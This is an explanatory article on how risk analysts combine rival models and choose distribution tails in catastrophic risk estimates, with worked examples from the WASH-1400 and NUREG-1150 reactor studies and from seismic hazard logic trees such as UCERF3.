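# Combining uncertain models and choosing distribution tails in catastrophic risk estimates

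## What an uncertain risk estimate contains

Catastrophic risk estimates quantify rare, very large harms, such as a reactor accident, a great earthquake, a pandemic, a world war or, in recent work, an attack planned with the help of an AI system. These events have happened rarely or never, so analysts cannot estimate their frequency by counting. They build models and question experts instead, and the models and experts often disagree by factors of ten or a hundred. To publish a figure, an analyst must decide how to combine the rival models, parameter values and opinions, and what shape and upper limit to give the distribution of possible harm. Readers seldom see either decision, though each can change the figure by a large factor.

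### Scenarios, likelihoods and consequences

Much of the vocabulary comes from nuclear engineering. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, divided a risk analysis into three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. The answer is a list of scenarios, each with a likelihood and a measure of damage, and they defined risk as the whole list, a "set of triplets". Engineering students still learn this definition, for instance from TU Delft's *Probabilistic Risk Analysis*. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, apply it to AI, where the scenarios are events that AI causes or makes worse.

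No list of scenarios is complete, as critics of early reactor studies pointed out. Kaplan and Garrick responded by adding a category called "other" for every scenario nobody has thought of, and treating its probability as something to estimate. There is always some evidence for this estimate, because none of those scenarios has happened yet. A new technology has only a short record without an accident, so the evidence is weak.

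An invented river town shows how the list becomes a curve. Each year the town has at most one flood, with a 1 in 10 chance of a flood that ruins 10 houses, a 1 in 100 chance of one that ruins 100, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of one that ruins 1,000. Adding these probabilities, starting from the worst flood, gives a 0.001 chance of losing at least 1,000 houses, a 0.011 chance of losing at least 100, and a 0.111 chance of losing at least 10. On a graph these sums form a staircase. A smooth line through the sums from a longer list gives the exceedance curve, which shows, for each size of harm, the yearly frequency or probability of harm at least that large.

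People often define risk as probability times consequence. Kaplan and Garrick preferred "probability and consequence", because multiplication can make a frequent small loss equal to a rare large one. The town's expected loss is three houses a year, although none of the three floods destroys three houses. Each flood contributes one house a year (0.1 × 10, 0.01 × 100 and 0.001 × 1,000), but the town can rebuild ten houses from its ordinary budget, while it might not survive the loss of a thousand.

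### Two kinds of uncertainty

The exceedance curve already accounts for chance, because nobody can tell whether next year will bring a flood. This chance variation is called aleatory uncertainty, and it would remain even if the analyst knew the right model and parameters. Epistemic uncertainty is a lack of knowledge about which model or parameter value is right. If the town has only sixty years of records, for example, the analyst cannot tell whether the thousand-house flood comes once in 1,000 years or once in 200.

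Random variation and lack of knowledge usually occur together. *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* (Li, Valdebenito and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of wind on a building. The wind varies at random, but engineers use past measurements to estimate how it varies, so their description of the randomness is also uncertain and improves as measurements accumulate.

Whether an uncertainty is aleatory or epistemic depends on the modeller. *Aleatory or epistemic?* (Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, 2009) calls an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it with more data or better models, and aleatory if not. The US National Academies' *Treatment of Uncertainty*, a chapter in a review of guidelines for earthquake hazard studies, gives the example of earthquakes in the eastern United States. If an analyst treats them as random points scattered over an area,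 most of the uncertainty is aleatory. If the analyst instead models the region as an unknown number of faults in unknown places, much more of it is epistemic, but the total is about the same. The chapter also compares a coin before the toss with the same coin after it has landed but before anyone has looked. The uncertainty has changed from aleatory to epistemic, but a sensible person would bet the same way.

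Uncertainty about AI risk is mostly epistemic. Touzet and colleagues say this is because there is little historical data, outside researchers often lack access to the models, and developers produce the systems by optimisation and have no blueprint of how they work inside.

### From one curve to a family

Kaplan and Garrick distinguished frequency, the result of repeated trials (real or imagined), from probability, a degree of confidence. If a power station ran for millions of years and someone recorded every accident, the record would give a single exceedance curve, in frequencies. Nobody has that record, so the analyst is unsure which curve it would give, and each combination of model and parameter values leads to a different one. The analyst therefore expresses epistemic uncertainty as a family of curves, each with a probability attached.

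A reader of such a family picks a level of damage and looks up the frequency that each curve gives for it. The curve marked 0.90 gives a frequency that, with 90% confidence, the true one does not exceed. Touzet and colleagues list six levels, taken from the risk analyst Elisabeth Paté-Cornell. From lowest to highest, they are: naming the hazard, worst cases, plausible upper bounds, best estimates, a single risk curve, and a family of curves. The single curve combines the two kinds of uncertainty, so a reader cannot tell whether a probability on it reflects well-understood randomness or a lack of knowledge.

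At any one level of damage, the family boils down to a list of frequencies with weights, and the usual summaries apply to it.

- The mean is the weighted average, and the median is the value with half the weight on either side. If nine people in a room earn 30,000 a year and a tenth earns 3 million, the mean income is 327,000 and the median 30,000.
- A percentile is the value below which a given share of the weight lies. A child at the 95th percentile for height is taller than 95 in 100 children of that age.
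- The 90% interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. A commuter gets one by striking out the quickest 5% and the slowest 5% of the year's journeys and noting the range that is left.

For a catastrophe, this interval describes how much the analyst knows about the frequency, not how much the harm varies from year to year.

### A tree with four paths

Analysts often organise the alternatives in a logic tree, a branching diagram of models and parameter values in which every complete path yields one risk estimate. Each alternative has a branch weight between 0 and 1, and the weights at each branching point sum to 1. The weight of a path is the product of the branch weights along it. The meaning of a branch weight is disputed. *Probabilistic Frequency Hazard Analysis* (2026), for example, borrows the logic tree from earthquake science to estimate how often a power grid's frequency strays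 from its proper value. Its tree has five branching points with two or three options each. The physics-based model gets a weight of 0.60 and a simpler rival gets 0.40, on the grounds that the first represents the relevant physics directly.

A smaller, invented tree shows the arithmetic. Two models, A and B, estimate the yearly probability of a catastrophe above some fixed size. Model A has weight 0.6 and model B has weight 0.4. Each model needs a parameter that could be low or high, and the analyst gives the two settings equal weight.

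| Path | Weight | Yearly probability | Contribution to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, low | 0.3 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.000003 |
| Model A, high | 0.3 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.00003 |
| Model B, low | 0.2 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.00002 |
| Model B, high | 0.2 | 1 in 100 | 0.002 |

The contributions add up to a mean of about 0.00205, or roughly 1 in 490. The median is 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000, which is about a twentieth of the mean. The last path has a fifth of the weight but supplies about 97% of the mean. Doubling the probability on that path therefore nearly doubles the mean, whereas underestimating the probability on the first path tenfold causes an error of little more than 1%.

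Averaging of this kind produces a mixture, or linear pool, which is the weighted arithmetic average of several distributions. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty from Random Variables at the Terminal Branches* (Brandenberg and a co-author, 2024) covers the general case, in which every path ends in a whole distribution and the combined result is their weighted sum. For example, suppose someone is waiting for a bus on a day that may be a public holiday. If the weekday timetable is 70% likely to apply and the holiday timetable 30%, the chance of waiting more than twenty minutes is 0.7 times the chance under the weekday timetable plus 0.3 times the chance under the holiday timetable.

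Suppose reviewers accept all four probabilities and disagree only about the weight of the last path, while the weights of the other three stay in the same proportions to one another.

| Weight of last path | Mean | Median | 95th percentile | Last path's share of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.00404 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 99% |
| 0.20 | 0.00205 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 97% |
| 0.10 | 0.00106 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 94% |
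| 0.04 | 0.00046 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 86% |
| 0.01 | 0.00017 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 60% |

The mean changes almost in proportion to the disputed weight, while the median does not change. The 95th percentile stays at 1 in 100 until the weight falls below 0.05, then drops straight to 1 in 10,000. At a weight of 0.04, the mean is more than four times the upper end of the 90% interval. A report that gave only the median and the interval would therefore hide the path that matters most. Giving only the mean would also be inadequate, because readers could not see how much the mean depends on a single judgement.

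In the same tree, an analyst could instead treat the low and high settings as conditions that vary at random from year to year (aleatory uncertainty) rather than as rival guesses at one fixed value (epistemic uncertainty). Averaging the two settings then gives each model a single yearly probability, 0.000055 for A and 0.00505 for B. The mean stays at 0.00205, but the median falls to 0.000055 and the 95th percentile halves. As the National Academies pointed out for earthquake hazard, the mean does not depend on how the modeller classifies the uncertainty, while the median and every other percentile do. A decision based on a percentile therefore rests partly on an arbitrary choice.

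That argument for the mean has limits. The National Academies allowed one exception, for cases where the mean is likely to change during a project's life. If new findings push the estimate over a legal threshold, strengthening a finished building is expensive, whereas a fall in the estimate brings only a modest gain, so building conservatively from the start can save money. Another limit is that the sorting makes no difference within one year but does over many. The chance of at least one catastrophe in a century is about 13% if the four original paths are rival guesses, but about 19% if chance picks a path afresh every year.

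None of the four paths covers the possibility that the whole analysis is mistaken. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) shows how much this omission can change an estimate. Its example is a report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report's argument has a serious flaw, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of the catastrophe if it does. The overall probability is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure, and almost all of it comes from the case where the argument is flawed. A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw may even be too low. The paper cites an analysis of biomedical papers which suggested that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 would be retracted if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the leading ones.

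An estimate of one in a billion can fall very little but rise a great deal, which is their reply to the objection that a flaw might just as well mean the true risk is lower. The reply works only for very small estimates. For example, adding the same flawed-argument branch to the four-path tree would leave its mean at 0.00205.

### The lognormal rule

Real trees can have thousands of paths, and many parameters can take any value in a range. Analysts then use Monte Carlo simulation, repeatedly drawing input values from their distributions and computing the result each time to build up a distribution of results. Throwing two dice ten thousand times and tallying the totals, instead of working out the odds, is the same method. Errors in the input distributions carry through to the results. The method also handles rare branches poorly unless the analyst takes special care. A path with weight 0.001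 turns up only about ten times in ten thousand draws, so if it supplies most of the mean, the answer will typically be off by about a third in either direction.

For the uncertainty about a frequency, the commonest choice of distribution is the lognormal, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows the familiar bell curve. It suits quantities that cannot be negative and that people know only to within some factor. Britton, Al Hassan and Ring, in *Uncertainty Estimation Cheat Sheet for Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, a guide for aerospace engineers, give its mean as exp(μ + σ²/2) and its median as exp(μ), where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the logarithm. Dividing one by the other leaves

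mean / median = exp(σ²/2).

The spread alone thus determines how far the mean lies above the median. A reader can calculate σ from a published 90% interval, because the 5th and 95th percentiles of a bell curve lie 1.645 standard deviations either side of the centre. If the interval spans a factor of 100, then σ = ln(100) / (2 × 1.645), which is about 1.40, and the mean is about 2.7 times the median. The mean is 9 times the median if the interval spans a factor of 1,000, and 50 times if it spans a factor of 10,000. Beyond a factor of about 50,000, the mean lies outside the 90% interval.

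The rule holds only for the lognormal, and two estimates with the same interval can have very different means. The four-path tree also has a 90% interval that spans a factor of 1,000, but its mean is 20 times its median, more than double what the rule would give.

Even after choosing the shape of a distribution, an analyst has to decide whether a single reported number is its mean, median or mode (the peak of the curve). Britton and colleagues take a supplier's figure of 50 failures per million hours and model the uncertainty with a lognormal whose 95th percentile is nine times its median. If 50 is the mean, the median is about 20. If 50 is the median, the mean is about 122, and if 50 is the mode, the mean is about 727. Aerospace analysts commonly hold the mean at the reported number and widen the spread around it. This shifts most of the distribution toward lower failure rates, so admitting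 more uncertainty makes the part look safer. Britton and colleagues recommend holding the median fixed instead, which is more cautious but correct only if the supplier's number was as likely to be too high as too low.

### Heavy tails and truncation

The tree dealt with the frequency of harm above one fixed size. The size of the harm also has a distribution, and its upper end, the tail, can matter more than everything below it. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than exponentially. For any positive s, the probability of exceeding x is much greater than exp(−sx) once x is large enough (*Insights into Tail-Based and Order Statistics*, 2025). Under a bell curve, by contrast, a value more than three standard deviations above the mean has a probability of about 0.0014, according to the textbook *Economic Networks* (2022), and values much further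 out hardly ever occur. The lognormal counts as heavy-tailed because it fails that book's test for a light tail, however small its σ.

City sizes have a heavy tail, while human heights have a light one. In *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events*, Clauset, Young and Gleditsch (2007) looked at the 600 largest cities in the United States, which had an average population of about 166,000. A bell curve fitted to these cities predicts that the largest would have about 780,000 people, but New York had 8 million. The cities fit a power law, a heavy-tailed distribution in which multiplying the size by a fixed factor always divides the frequency by a fixed factor. If Americans' heights followed a power law with the same average height as today, about 10,000 people would be as tall as a giraffe and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building.

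The exponent of a power law's exceedance curve is its tail index, and a smaller index means a heavier tail. The floods in the invented town have an index of about 1, because each tenfold rise in damage makes a flood ten times rarer. If the list continued past 1,000 houses in the same pattern, a flood that ruins 10,000 houses, at 1 in 10,000 a year, would add another house to the expected yearly loss, and so would each tenfold larger flood after it. The sum would grow without limit, so the mean would be infinite, as it is for any power law with an index of 1 or below.

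The town has a finite number of houses, and truncation puts such a limit into the calculation. The analyst sets the probability of values beyond a chosen bound to zero and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. Rerolling two dice whenever their total is above ten truncates the distribution of totals in the same way. The expected loss is three houses a year with a bound of 1,000 houses, four with a bound of 10,000, and six with a bound of a million. When the tail index is below 1, each tenfold increase in the bound adds more to the expected loss than the one before, so the choice of bound can almost entirely determine the estimate.

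The number of houses sets an obvious upper bound, but few catastrophes have such a clear one. In *The Need for Upper Bounds on Seismic Ground Motion*, Strasser, Bommer and Abrahamson (2004) called for truncating the lognormal distribution because, without a bound, it had produced estimates of extremely violent shaking in some important earthquake studies. They insisted that the bound should come from the physical processes that limit the shaking.

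## Reactor accidents and the error bounds of the 1975 safety study

By 1975 the United States had about 50 commercial nuclear power plants. Their water-cooled reactors had run for some 200 reactor-years (one reactor running for one year) without melting a core, the mass of uranium fuel that produces the heat. Only a melted core could release large amounts of radioactivity, so the risk to the public depended mainly on how often cores would melt. The clean record was weak evidence that melting was rare, because even if cores melted once in 100 reactor-years, there would be a 13% chance of seeing none in 200.

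The Atomic Energy Commission therefore recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to calculate the frequency. Wellock recounts in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* that Rasmussen proposed to calculate the probabilities of countless chains of component failures and combine them. The work took three years and involved 60 people. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission published it in 1975 as the *Reactor Safety Study*, which engineers usually call WASH-1400.

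### Event trees and fault trees

An event tree starts with one failure, such as a burst cooling pipe, and branches according to whether each successive safety system works or fails. After a pipe bursts, the chain reaction stops, but radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel, so the core melts unless the emergency cooling works. If it melts, further branches cover whether the sprays and filters trap the radioactivity and whether the building contains it. These branches represent events that may happen, whereas the branches of a logic tree represent rival beliefs about the world.

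A fault tree runs backward from a failure to its possible causes. Emergency cooling might fail because its two pumps both break down, or because their shared power supply fails. The first cause requires two failures, so the analyst multiplies their probabilities. Either cause is enough, so the analyst adds that product to the probability of a power supply failure (a close approximation when both numbers are small). Each fault tree supplies the failure probability for one branch of an event tree.

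Reactors had not been running long enough to supply most of the component failure rates, so Rasmussen's team took many from fossil-fuelled power stations and chemical plants. The team gave each rate a lognormal distribution, with a range that usually spanned a factor of 10 or 100 from bottom to top, and in a few cases 1,000. They then used Monte Carlo simulation to propagate these ranges through the trees.

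### A chain of three failures

Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, an outside review of WASH-1400, gave a simple example of such a chain. An accident needs three independent failures, each with a probability of 1 in 100, so its own probability is

1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1 in 1,000,000.

Engineers can't directly measure a probability of one in a million, but they can observe failures that happen one time in a hundred. They also get warnings, because the first two failures should occur together about a hundred times for every accident.

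Suppose each 1 in 100 is only the median of a lognormal distribution whose 90% interval spans a factor of 10. Unrelated errors can partly cancel, because the analyst may have overestimated one rate and underestimated another. But if all three rates come from the same unsuitable data, they are likely to be wrong in the same direction.

| Errors in the three rates | Median | 90% interval | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
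| Unrelated | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 7.4 million to 1 in 136,000 | 1 in 480,000 |
| Identical | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 32 million to 1 in 32,000 | 1 in 110,000 |

Multiplying uncertain rates widens the range, but adding up many separate chains narrows it if their errors are unrelated. This helps explain how WASH-1400 could end with a narrower range than many of its inputs. Rasmussen's team estimated the frequency of core melts at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year and gave its accident probabilities an uncertainty of a factor of 5 either way. Applied to the core-melt estimate, that gives a range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 4,000.

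The team estimated deaths from core meltdowns using 140,000 combinations of radioactive releases, weather records and census data. For each plant, it put the yearly chance of an accident that would soon kill at least 100 people at 1 in 10 million, and at least 1,000 people at 1 in 100 million. The largest accident it reported would kill 3,300 people and had a probability of about 1 in a billion.

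### Failures with a common cause

The multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent. A common-cause failure is a single event, such as a fire, an earthquake or a maintenance error, that disables several components at once. If two pumps each fail 1 time in 100 and their failures are independent, both fail 1 time in 10,000. But if a tenth of the first pump's failures come from something that also stops the second, both fail about 1 time in 900, and assuming independence would make the estimate eleven times too low.

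A fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in March 1975 disabled several safety systems that were supposed to be independent, partly because the builders had broken the rules on keeping their cables apart. After five and a half hours the operators had lost control of all eleven pressure relief valves, though they repaired them in time. Rasmussen's team later treated the failure time of the last four valves as random and calculated a 63% chance that they would have failed sooner. Lewis and colleagues pointed out that these valves had failed because the air tank they shared ran out. The same method would give a car that has just used up a full tank of fuel in 250 miles about a 15% chance of driving 500 miles on the next tank.

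WASH-1400, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's study, did allow for common causes in many places. Where one system's failure would disable another, for instance, it replaced the product of two probabilities with a single, larger one. Where the team could not model the connection, it calculated a lower bound that assumed independence and an upper bound that assumed strong dependence, then took their geometric mean (the square root of their product). The result is practically the same as that of a geometric pool, which takes the weighted geometric mean of the odds, because tiny probabilities are almost equal to their odds.

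The most disputed use of this rule concerned three neighbouring control rods, which shut a reactor down. If a single rod fails 1 time in 10,000 and the rods fail independently, all three fail together 1 time in a trillion. If instead one failure in a hundred affects all three, they fail together 1 time in a million.

The geometric mean of one in a trillion and one in a million is one in a billion. The arithmetic mean is about 1 in 2 million, 500 times higher. The geometric mean is much lower because the independent model strongly influences it, although Lewis and colleagues considered that model absurd. Making the lower bound a hundred times smaller would cut the geometric mean tenfold and leave the arithmetic mean almost unchanged.

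The team justified the square root by assuming a lognormal distribution with the two bounds placed symmetrically, but under that assumption the square root gives the median rather than the mean. If the bounds mark a 90% interval, the mean is about 1 in 150,000, higher than the upper bound.

Lewis and colleagues preferred an estimate based on experience. In 659 reactor-years, inspectors had once found a shutdown system that would not have worked. This implied a failure probability 4 to 5 times the WASH-1400 figure for the whole system. The two averages for the three rods differed by a much larger factor.

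### The Lewis committee's verdict

The committee, led by the physicist Harold Lewis, could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low. Some omissions, such as the weak treatment of common causes, made reactors look safer, while others, such as ignoring operators' ability to improvise, made them look more dangerous. But the committee was sure that the error bounds were "greatly understated". It considered the factor of 5 too small but had no time to calculate a replacement. Lewis repeated the distinction between the risk and its uncertainty in an interview on *Nuclear Reactors*, an episode of The MacNeil/Lehrer Report.

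Lewis and colleagues thought that, where there were data to fit, the lognormal shape would rarely cause an error of more than a factor of two or three. They were more concerned about uncertainties the team had left out. The team had studied two reactors in detail and extended the results to 98 others without widening the error bounds. For cancers, it used a model in which radiation adds a fixed number of cases, and gave no weight to another in which radiation multiplies the existing rate. The second model would have raised the estimate by a factor of 1.5 to 4.

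Some readers also mistook the medians in WASH-1400 for means. The committee treated this as a problem of clarity, but the mean also depends on the width of the uncertainty range. If 1 in 20,000 is the median of a lognormal distribution and the factor of 5 marks its 90% interval, the mean is about 1 in 12,000. With the same median and a factor of 20, the mean is about 1 in 3,800, so understating the uncertainty can understate the expected risk.

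Science Applications, Inc., a contractor on the original study, replied in *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study*. It defended the estimate as cautious and said the mean was most likely 12 times too high. But it also said the error bars were 13 times too small, so both sides agreed that the stated range was too narrow.

The committee most harshly criticized the executive summary, the part that most politicians and members of the public read. Its charts compared reactors with fires, air crashes and hurricanes, and showed the risk from 100 reactors as about equal to that from meteorites. They counted only deaths soon after an accident and left out later cancers. Reviewers of the draft had asked for the label "early fatalities", but the study team kept "fatalities". The factor of 5 appeared only in notes under the charts.

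### What the Commission did in 1979

In January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary of WASH-1400. It also said, in a statement its chairman sent to Congress (Hendrie, 1979), that it no longer regarded the overall risk estimate as reliable. It told its staff not to use the risk curves without indicating their wide uncertainty, and to send out copies of the study only with the Lewis report.

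The Commission kept the method and supported its wider use in regulation. Staff could still compare designs or rank accident sequences, because an error that affects both sides of a comparison may partly cancel. Ten weeks later, part of a core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania after a small loss of coolant that the operators misread. WASH-1400 had identified small coolant leaks and human error as important contributors to risk, and the Lewis committee had complained that the Commission's priorities did not reflect these findings.

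### The 1990 study of five plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission followed WASH-1400 with *Severe Accident Risks* (1990), known as NUREG-1150, which covered five plants. Where data and computer models left an important question open, such as the pressure at which a containment building would burst, the analysts convened a panel of experts. Each expert gave a probability distribution, and the analysts averaged the distributions with equal weights, a choice that earthquake analysts have debated at length. The Commission also paid more attention to outside review. It set up a committee in June 1989 to examine the second draft (Taylor 1990, *Final Reports of the NUREG-1150 Review Committees*).

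The analysts used Latin hypercube sampling, a stratified form of Monte Carlo simulation, to carry the uncertainties through the calculation. For 200 runs, the method divides each input's distribution into 200 slices of equal probability, draws one value from each slice, and pairs the values of different inputs at random. Exactly ten runs then use a value from the top 5% of any given input, whereas ordinary random draws might easily produce five or fifteen. The sample can still miss rare combinations, since 200 runs have only about a 41% chance of including one in which two particular inputs are both in their top 5%.

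The analysts reported a mean, a median and the 5th and 95th percentiles. The figures below give the yearly frequency of core damage at the Surry plant in Virginia from internal causes, which exclude earthquakes and fires.

| 5th percentile | Median | Mean | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 150,000 | 1 in 43,000 | 1 in 25,000 | 1 in 7,700 |

This interval spans a factor of about 19, slightly less than the factor of 25 that the Lewis committee had found too narrow. The two are not directly comparable, since the later range covers one plant and only some causes of accidents. Even so, better methods did not produce a wider interval. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission advised caution about any frequency below 1 in 100,000 because of remaining uncertainties, including those from events the analysis left out. The lower end of the Surry interval is below that level.

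### What each level of treatment hides

*Uncertainties in risk analysis* (Paté-Cornell, 1996) distinguished six levels of treating uncertainty, from naming a hazard to producing a family of risk curves. Past reactor studies include examples of most of these levels.

| Level | Reactor example | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the hazard | A core can melt | How likely and how harmful a melt would be |
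| Worst case | The largest release anyone can imagine | How unlikely it is, and whether something worse is possible |
| Plausible upper bound | A 1957 government study of the consequences of large accidents | How much caution went into the bound |
| Best estimate | A typical core melt kills fewer than one person | The rare accidents that kill thousands |
| Single risk curve | The charts in the WASH-1400 executive summary | How much of the curve reflects chance and how much reflects ignorance |
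| Family of curves | The percentiles in NUREG-1150 | The weights behind the curves, and any model or accident left out |

A higher level takes more work, which a simple decision may not justify. If a plant would be safe enough even at a plausible upper bound on its risk, for example, its owner has little reason to pay for a family of curves. Upper bounds are less useful for comparing two hazards, because one analyst may have been far more cautious than the other.

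Even with a family of curves, a reader who trusts one expert on a panel more than the others cannot recalculate the result unless the analysts publish each expert's distribution separately.

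## Earthquake hazard and the logic tree

The core-damage figures for Surry leave out earthquakes, which a nuclear plant must also survive. Its designers need to know how often the ground will shake hard enough to damage it, which a probabilistic seismic hazard study estimates for a single site. The historical record alone is rarely enough to make this estimate. Zanetti (2023) points out in *Confidence in Probabilistic Risk Assessment* that catalogues of strong earthquakes and other natural disasters often cover only a few centuries, whereas fully checking a hazard model would take thousands of years of data.

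In 1984 Kulkarni, Youngs and Coppersmith proposed putting the rival models into a logic tree. *Comparison of the Ranges of Uncertainty Captured in Different Seismic-Hazard Studies* (Douglas, Ulrich and colleagues, 2014) reproduces one of their results, a distribution of possible frequencies for one level of shaking at a nuclear plant in Hanford, Washington State. Nearly every hazard study now uses a logic tree, but specialists still disagree about what its weights mean.

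### From earthquakes to a hazard curve

A hazard study starts with a source model, which describes where earthquakes can happen and how often. A magnitude model then divides them by size, usually with the Gutenberg–Richter formula, in which the number of earthquakes of magnitude m is 10^(a − bm). The constant a reflects how active the area is, and b reflects how quickly earthquakes become rarer as magnitude rises. If b is 1, they become ten times rarer with each one-unit increase in magnitude.

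Small differences in b can substantially change the estimated number of large earthquakes. Zanetti gives an example tree with b values of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1. For the same number of magnitude 5 earthquakes, a b of 0.9 gives 2.5 times as many magnitude 7 earthquakes as a b of 1.1. Some studies suggest that the formula fails near faults, so a tree may also include a model with a different form.

A ground-motion model estimates the shaking at the site from the earthquake's magnitude, its distance and the type of ground. A common measure is peak ground acceleration, expressed as a fraction of g, the acceleration due to gravity. Two earthquakes of the same magnitude at the same distance can shake a site differently, so the model gives a spread of values. This spread is aleatory uncertainty, while uncertainty about which ground-motion model to use is epistemic.

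Suppose only two kinds of earthquake can affect a site. A moderate one happens once in 50 years and has a 2% chance of shaking the site harder than 0.3 g. A large one happens once in 1,000 years and has a 40% chance of doing so. The yearly frequency of shaking above 0.3 g is then

0.02 × 0.02 + 0.001 × 0.4 = 0.0008,

or once in 1,250 years. Repeating the sum for other levels of shaking produces an exceedance curve, which seismologists call a hazard curve. Engineers often convert the frequency into a probability over a building's life. Shaking with a 2% chance of occurring in 50 years, for instance, comes about once in 2,475 years.

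### One curve for each path

*Logic-trees*, a chapter in the manual for the hazard program OpenQuake, gives an example with a single fault. The fault could slope into the ground at any of three angles, and two ground-motion models are plausible. The tree therefore has six paths, and the program calculates a complete hazard curve for each.

The analyst combines the curves by taking the weighted mean and the percentiles of their frequencies at each level of shaking, which gives a mean curve and a set of percentile curves. OpenQuake's guidance is to run every path only if the tree has at most a few tens of them. For larger trees, the program can draw paths at random, choosing each branch with a probability equal to its weight.

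An analyst could instead pick a frequency and average the levels of shaking. Bommer and Scherbaum pointed out in *The Use and Misuse of Logic Trees in Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* that this can give a different answer. Suppose that two curves have equal weight, and that on both of them doubling the shaking makes it four times rarer. One curve puts the once-in-10,000-years shaking at 0.2 g and the other at 0.6 g, so the average is 0.40 g. But averaging the frequencies shows that shaking above 0.40 g occurs once in 8,000 years, and that the once-in-10,000-years level is 0.45 g. Douglas and colleagues regard averaging the frequencies as correct, but they found that studies very rarely state which method they used.

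### California's 21,600 paths

The third Uniform California Earthquake Rupture Forecast (UCERF3) is the source model for California in the 2014 US national hazard maps. *Deaggregation of Uncertainty in Seismic Hazard* (Powers, Shome and Petersen, 2017) lists the branching points and weights of UCERF3.

| Branching point | Options | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Map of the faults | 2 | 0.5 each |
| How fast each fault slips | 4 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.1 |
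| Magnitude for a given size of rupture | 5 | 0.2 each |
| How slip varies along a rupture | 2 | 0.5 each |
| Yearly number of earthquakes of magnitude 5 or more | 6.5, 7.9 or 9.6 | 0.1, 0.6, 0.3 |
| Largest magnitude away from the mapped faults | 7.3, 7.6 or 7.9 | 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 |
| Where earthquakes away from the faults occur | 2 | 0.5 each |

Multiplying the numbers of options gives 1,440 source paths. The US Geological Survey (USGS) then added five ground-motion models, each in three versions, which brought the total to 21,600 paths. Even the heaviest of the 1,440 source paths has a weight of only 0.0036, and the lightest has a weight of 0.000025.

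The working group that built UCERF3 often gave options equal weight when it had no reason to prefer one. But for the yearly number of earthquakes, it gave the high value three times the weight of the low one, partly because geological evidence suggests that large earthquakes were more frequent in the distant past than in the records since 1850.

The group set the weights for fault slip less directly. It gave 0.3 each to the two models that stayed closest to the geological evidence, and at first 0.2 each to two that relied more on satellite measurements of ground movement. One of the satellite-based models then produced alarmingly high slip rates on some faults, so the group cut its weight to 0.1 and raised the other's to 0.3 to keep the original balance between geology and satellite data. Because that increase resulted from a different model's poor performance, it is hard to interpret the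 weight as the probability that the model is true.

Powers and colleagues calculated the hazard for every path through the logic tree at 40 sites in California and ranked the branching points by how much each choice changed the result. The choice of ground-motion model, the extra versions of each model, and the fault slip rates had large effects. The maximum magnitude assumed for earthquakes away from the faults and the variation of slip along a rupture had little effect.

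The USGS had few recordings made close to large earthquakes, so it added two versions of each ground-motion model, one with stronger shaking and one with weaker shaking. It gave each added version a weight of 0.185 and the original a weight of 0.63. It set the size of the adjustment by judgement, assuming an uncertainty of 50% for earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more within 10 kilometres. In downtown Los Angeles, this general allowance for missing data had a larger effect than any other branching point in the logic tree.

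The USGS typically publishes only the mean curve. For Los Angeles, the mean changed little between the 2008 and 2014 editions, by far less than the range across the logic tree's paths. A reader who saw only the two means could easily conclude, wrongly, that the hazard was known precisely.

Instead of using every path in a large logic tree, insurers often estimate earthquake losses from the single path whose hazard is closest to the mean at important locations. Kotha, Bazzurro and Pagani (2018), in *Effects of Epistemic Uncertainty in Seismic Hazard Estimates on Building Portfolio Losses*, tested this shortcut on groups of up to 3,213 identical houses around San Francisco Bay, comparing its results with those from a full tree of 16 paths. The shortcut could bias the mean loss, and it understated the range containing the middle 70% of loss estimates. One earthquake can damage thousands of houses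 at once, so a path that matches the mean hazard at each house can still give the wrong distribution for their combined loss.

### What a branch weight means

The formula for the weighted mean comes from probability theory and assumes that exactly one option at each branching point is right, so the options must exclude one another and cover every possibility. Bommer and Scherbaum questioned whether real trees meet these conditions. OpenQuake's manual describes the second as harder to accept, because it requires complete knowledge of the alternatives. No seismologist thinks that any of the 21,600 paths describes California exactly, so if a weight were the probability that a path is true, every weight should be zero.

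Musson (2012) answered in *On the nature of logic trees in probabilistic seismic hazard assessment* that models are never true, but some are better than others. On this view, a weight is the probability that a model is better than the others under consideration. Exactly one model must be the best, so the weights can sum to 1 even if no model is true. In 2011, Scherbaum and Kuehn had similarly interpreted a weight as a degree of belief that a model is the one analysts should use.

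Musson's definition makes the weights coherent, but the resulting mean is still only as good as the best model. Suppose one model gives a yearly probability of 1 in 1,000 and another gives 1 in 10,000, and the analyst is 70% confident that the second is better. The weighted mean is 0.00037. If the real probability is 1 in 100, the mean is 27 times too low, even if the analyst judged the two models correctly.

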